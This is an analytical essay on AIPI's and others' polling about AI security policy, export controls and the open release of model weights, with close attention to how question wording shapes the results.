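In January 2025 AIPI asked respondents which of two kinds of policy they preferred for keeping the United States ahead of China in AI. Forty-five percent chose export controls and security requirements to restrict China's ability to develop powerful AI quickly, 25% chose subsidies and less regulation to increase America's ability, and 30% were not sure. Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers.

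The question was worded as if staying ahead of China were the goal, and voters were asked only how to do it. Those who thought the race itself was the danger had to choose a way of winning it or say "not sure," and some of the 30% may have been such voters. The question is still one of AIPI's more useful measures of what other voters think of the industry's warning, because it offered deregulation as a way to stay ahead and few people chose it.

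But each option combined two policies. Someone who wanted both subsidies and strict rules had no option that fit, and neither did someone who liked export controls but not new requirements for American companies. So the 25% doesn't measure support for deregulation alone, nor the 45% support for export controls alone.

### Security before innovation: a series that isn't a trend

AIPI has repeatedly asked whether AI policy should put security or innovation first. The answers look like a series, but the options changed.

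| Survey | Security option | Innovation option | Security | Innovation | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, US respondents | "Keeping dangerous models out of the hands of bad actors" | "Providing the benefits of AI to everyone" | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| January 2025, US respondents | "Keeping powerful AI models out of the hands of America's enemies" | "Giving AI developers the freedom to innovate," plus benefits for the public | 52% | 27% | 21% |
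| January 2026, likely voters in ten districts | Keeping "powerful AI technology" from America's enemies, plus "maintaining America's strategic advantage" | Same as January 2025 | 69% | 21% | 11% |
| June 10–11, 2026, likely voters | Same as January 2026 | Same as January 2025 | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| June 18, 2026, likely voters | "Protecting national security" by denying powerful AI to America's enemies | Promoting innovation to help US companies "develop AI faster and create new products" | 67% | 21% | 12% |

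The share of voters favoring security fell during 2024 and recovered by 2026, but the poll wording also changed. In May 2024, the security option was to keep "dangerous" models from "bad actors," a term that covers criminals and terrorists as well as foreign states, which made it hard to oppose. In January 2025, the models were "powerful" instead, and the opposing option now included the word "freedom." Both changes would lower the security share even if nobody's opinion had changed.

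The next version added America's strategic advantage to the security option and did not change the innovation option. Voters who mainly wanted America to win the AI race could now choose security, as could those who feared what enemies would do with AI. A year earlier, voters focused on winning the race might well have chosen innovation. AIPI had also switched from a general sample to likely voters, who may have firmer opinions, and the share who were not sure fell by about half.

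On June 18, AIPI dropped the phrase about strategic advantage, and 67% chose security, which is within the margin of error of the 71% a week earlier. AIPI also rewrote both options, so the similar results do not show whether the phrase made a difference. The new innovation option offered speed and new products instead of benefits to the public. Only the January and June 10–11 surveys of 2026 used identical text. Their results differ by two points, and they covered different populations.

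The series supports Colson's comment, in the AI Policy Institute's release on the June 18 poll, that "voters consistently place security first" when the question sets security against innovation. Every version of the question produced a majority for security. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) includes a February 2026 poll in eight states with competitive Senate races, which found a four-to-one preference for keeping AI from enemies. The size of the majority depends too much on the wording to support any further argument.

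The same caution applies to a June 18 question on chip sales, in which 64% preferred restricting sales "when needed to protect U.S. national security" and 25% preferred helping American companies sell more. The words "when needed" presuppose the main point in dispute, because opponents of controls usually deny that a given restriction is needed.

### What this implies for rules at home

AIPI presents security from adversaries and safety at home as parts of one message. In the release on the district and state polls, Beall called for legislation because powerful AI "requires safeguards and it cannot fall into the wrong hands." But a voter can easily want one without the other. Feith argues that export controls are fully compatible with light regulation at home, just as free enterprise never required America to sell rockets to the Soviet Union. A voter who agrees would support all the restrictions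 in this section but might oppose every safety test.

In the June 10–11 survey, 64% supported export controls and 65% wanted mandatory government review of advanced models, so between 29% and 64% held both views. AIPI's data could show the exact share, but its crosstabs don't compare answers to the two questions.

The reasons people give for export controls overlap with the case for safety rules. American Compass asked respondents who opposed at least some chip sales which argument they found most compelling. The most popular was that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime, ahead of the arguments about winning the race and Chinese theft of technology. Some of these respondents presumably worry about the technology itself, and others only about China having it.

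Mandatory cybersecurity is the policy that most directly regulates American developers in order to keep their models from foreign governments. In June 2026 voters supported it by 70% to 14%, despite critics' warning about compliance costs and slower development. Voters will evidently accept some burden on American companies if it is meant to counter a foreign adversary.

Concern about China can also weaken support for domestic rules. In the January 2026 district poll, 76% supported a bill requiring safety tests, which opponents said would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Only 58% supported a milder bill that would reward voluntary tests with protection from lawsuits. In its question about the milder bill, AIPI included a warning from opponents that it could "let China get ahead," though the bills also differ in other ways.

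## Whether powerful models should be openly released

An export ban on AI models would achieve little if American developers could still publish the same models online. The AI Policy Institute's second poll, in September 2023, found that 47% of voters opposed "open sourcing" powerful AI models, 23% supported it and 30% did neither. Colson concluded that Americans were "wary of the proliferation of powerful AI models."

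In May 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked again, this time after briefly summarizing the debate. Opponents of open release outnumbered supporters by almost four to one.

| Should we open source powerful AI models? | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 56% | 48% | 48% | 74% |
| Yes | 15% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Don't know | 29% | 27% | 37% | 21% |

AIPI returned to the subject twice that summer. TIME wrote that the late June poll, which asked about racing China, suggested voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, but gave no percentage. The July poll reported in *What voters want on AI from Trump* was also AIPI's, although POLITICO called the pollster the "Artificial Intelligence Polling Institute." J.D. Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, had defended open models as a protection for free speech, so AIPI tested his ideas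 by asking respondents to choose between more secure models that would protect against Chinese competition and less secure ones that might protect free speech. Respondents favored keeping advanced AI from China by a 43-point margin.

The result shows only that voters rank the free-speech case for open models below security from China, not that few voters share it, as POLITICO concluded. The option's description also included the main charge against open models, that they are "less secure". Better evidence against Vance's case is that only 31%, apparently of Trump voters, agreed that open source would solve political bias in AI. The complaint of bias was itself fairly common, and in AIPI's September 2023 poll, almost three times as many voters thought AI models had a liberal bias as thought they had a conservative one.

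### Code, weights and the missing arguments

In its May 2024 question, AIPI defined an open source model as one whose code is public, so anyone can run or change it. TIME also wrote of companies releasing their "source code." But a model's code is a fairly short program that sets out its structure and how to run it. A rival with only the code must still train the model, which often requires spending an enormous amount on chips, data and electricity, while someone who has the weights can run it immediately.

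Taken literally, then, AIPI's question was about a much less consequential kind of release. Most respondents probably didn't take it literally, because the definition goes on to say that anyone can use and alter the model, which is what makes open-weight release controversial. AIPI's pollsters avoided the word "weights" in 2023, accepting what they called "a slight cost of technical precision." "Slight" seems fair for the headline result, but the imprecision matters more for policy. Respondents didn't learn that a developer can never recall published weights, which would probably have increased opposition, or that running the largest models takes expensive hardware, which might have reduced it.

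The arguments for and against were about equally long, but the one against was more vivid. Supporters said open release "democratizes AI" and spreads its power and benefits instead of leaving them with a few organizations. Opponents said bad actors could use the models to build biological weapons and spread propaganda. A person who has never thought about the subject will find a biological weapon easier to picture than a concentration of power. The preceding question, on the model-export ban, had also mentioned terrorists using American models in cyber and biological attacks, so that danger was fresh in respondents' minds.

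AIPI left out several of the better arguments for open models. Outside researchers can closely examine a published model for flaws that its developer missed or didn't disclose. Small companies can build products on it without depending on a larger competitor, which the line about concentrated power only implies. If American companies don't publish good models, developers in the US and abroad may build on Chinese ones.

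The concentration argument did have a receptive audience, since 73% of respondents in the same survey agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate their own industry. But only 15% wanted open release, so most people who distrusted the executives didn't see it as the remedy. Supporters of open models sometimes add that the big companies call for safety rules to shut out competitors. Most voters didn't share that suspicion in September 2023, when 68% thought companies advocating strict controls were trying to do what was best for the public and 31% thought they were serving themselves.

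The polls on SB 1047, the California safety bill, give some idea of how a fuller argument for open source might affect opinion. In the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the case for open source was a worry that such laws would hurt small and open-source developers most. The version that Dean Ball helped write made harm to open-source AI the opponents' main argument, and support for the bill was about the same. But these voters were judging safety rules for developers, and many people could want both those rules and open models.

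### Long questions and short ones

Long questions like the one from May 2024 make it easier for a pollster to favor a side, and AIPI's often lean somewhat toward caution. AIPI could respond that short questions without arguments also produce cautious majorities, and that rewording alone is unlikely to reverse a result found in so many polls.

AIPI's May 2024 survey partly supports this defense. When AIPI asked whether AI progress should go faster or slower, with no other option, 83% said slower and 17% faster. When it asked the same people whether it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed," 50% agreed and 33% disagreed. Caution led on both short questions, by 66 points on the first and 17 on the second, so the wording did not create the lead but strongly affected its size.

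The survey had only a long question on open release, with no short version for comparison. The direction of the result is probably right, since a few loaded phrases are unlikely to produce a gap as wide as 56% to 15%, but the exact figures are less reliable. Opinion itself might also change, because people often resist an unfamiliar technology and accept it later, and few voters in 2024 can have thought much about who should hold a model's weights.

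### Two results that don't make a trend

Opposition rose from 47% in September 2023 to 56% in May 2024, and support fell from 23% to 15%. The polls had margins of error of ±3.2 and ±4.9 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about √(3.2² + 4.9²), or 5.9 points. The 9-point rise in opposition is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

That still doesn't show that Americans were turning against open models. *What does the public think about AI*, a guide to survey research on the subject, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask. All three differed between these polls. YouGov interviewed voters from its own panel in 2023, while AIPI ran the 2024 survey itself and did not describe its respondents as voters. AIPI also presented the 2024 question as a debate in which one side warned of biological weapons. Any of these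 differences could move a result by 9 points when nearly a third of respondents had no opinion.

The party gap on open release is poor evidence that Republicans have a settled objection to open models. Republicans were 26 points more likely than Democrats to say no, well beyond the roughly 12 points that chance could explain for groups of this size. But the Republicans in that sample were especially worried about AI in general, with 73% more concerned than excited about it, compared with 53% of Democrats. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute found a much smaller difference, 53% to 48%, and by June 2026, according to its *AI Toplines* (2026), Democrats were the more concerned party by 61% to 52%. The gap on open release may therefore have come from a temporary difference in general worry, or from an unusual group of Republican panelists.

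### The best open models are now Chinese

AIPI's 2024 questions reflected the main worry about open release at the time, which was that American models would reach the wrong people. The best open-weight models now come from China. In June 2026, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot released several highly capable open models at almost the same time as the US government placed its temporary export controls on two Anthropic models. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes a resulting tension in American strategy, which promotes open models to extend the country's influence while restricting access to its most advanced closed systems.

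Supporters of American open models argue that developers will build on whatever good model they can get, and that whoever supplies it gains influence over the products and standards that follow. Demand for Chinese models is already strong. Jiang reports in *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* that the consultancy Artificial Analysis surveyed more than 1,000 AI users worldwide in 2025, and that 71% of those in the United States and 87% in the European Union were willing to adopt Chinese language models. More than half said they would use only models hosted outside Chinese infrastructure. Open weights make this possible because an American company can download a Chinese model and run it on its own servers, so distrust of Beijing needn't keep Chinese models out of American products. The survey sampled AI users rather than voters, but ordinary consumers have shown interest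 too. RAND cites a report that the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reached first place in the American Play Store in January 2025.

The argument against open release is that it undermines export controls on chips, which are meant to leave Chinese developers with less computing power for training. If an American company trains a model on chips that China can't buy and then publishes the weights, a Chinese company gets the result of that computing without owning the chips. It can run the model or use it as the starting point for its own.

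Open release also weakens safeguards. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Someone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away without the developer knowing. A developer can also release a model in cautious stages only if it keeps the weights. Anthropic did this in April 2026, as the AI Policy Institute recounts, when it limited access to Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to vetted partners working on defense.

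Much of the disagreement depends on how an American model compares with those anyone can already download. If it is no better than the leading Chinese open models, publishing it gives terrorists and foreign governments little that they lack, and may win users for American technology. If it is well ahead, as the leading closed American models are, publishing it gives them new capabilities. A government could reasonably encourage the first kind of release and forbid the second. American Compass offered its respondents a similar compromise on chips, allowing the sale of older ones, and a third chose it. AIPI's question about "powerful AI models" had no middle option, so the 56% who said no may include people who would support publishing older models.

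In 2024, a voter worried about China had a straightforward reason to oppose open release, since it would give American technology to a rival. Now that China leads in open models, the same voter might favor releasing some American ones so that the rest of the world doesn't come to depend on Chinese ones. The 43-point margin from July 2024 doesn't show which such voters would prefer, because AIPI treated security from China and openness as opposites.

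### What AIPI has asked since

AIPI does not appear to have published a result on open release since July 2024. Its national questionnaires of January 2025 and June 10–11, 2026 contain no question about it, and neither does its January 2026 questionnaire for ten House districts. The recent releases it lists on its website cover other subjects. Its evidence therefore predates the Chinese model releases that changed the debate.

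Some of the AI Policy Institute's newer questions concern policies that would affect open-weight developers. The question on legal responsibility is from its district poll, and the others are from its national surveys.

| Policy | Survey | For | Against or alternative | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release only after a government board certifies a model, rather than no regulation | January 2025 | 73% | 7% | The board could block publication |
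| Legal responsibility for companies when people use their models to cause serious harm | January 2026 | 68% | 15% | Developers might have to answer for copies they can't control |
| Safety tests before public release | June 2026 | 71% | 13% | Developers could still publish models after testing |
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | June 2026 | 86% | 6% | Developers couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers |

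Voters who support these policies want checks on release, but they don't necessarily oppose open models. Someone could want safety tests and still accept a company publishing any model that passes. The question on legal responsibility is closer to the dispute over open release, because it included critics' argument that the policy would "unfairly punish developers for misuse by bad actors." An open-weight developer would make the same objection, and only 15% of respondents opposed the policy after reading it.

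The off switch is the hardest of the four to reconcile with open release. AIPI's report on the survey lists withdrawing customers' access as one way to shut a model down, but a developer can't withdraw access from someone who has already downloaded the weights. The report also lists cutting power to data centers, which for an open model would require finding every copy. A strict guarantee of an off switch would therefore rule out publishing the most powerful models. But AIPI didn't tell respondents how the switch would work or mention open models, so they had no reason to think they were giving anything up.
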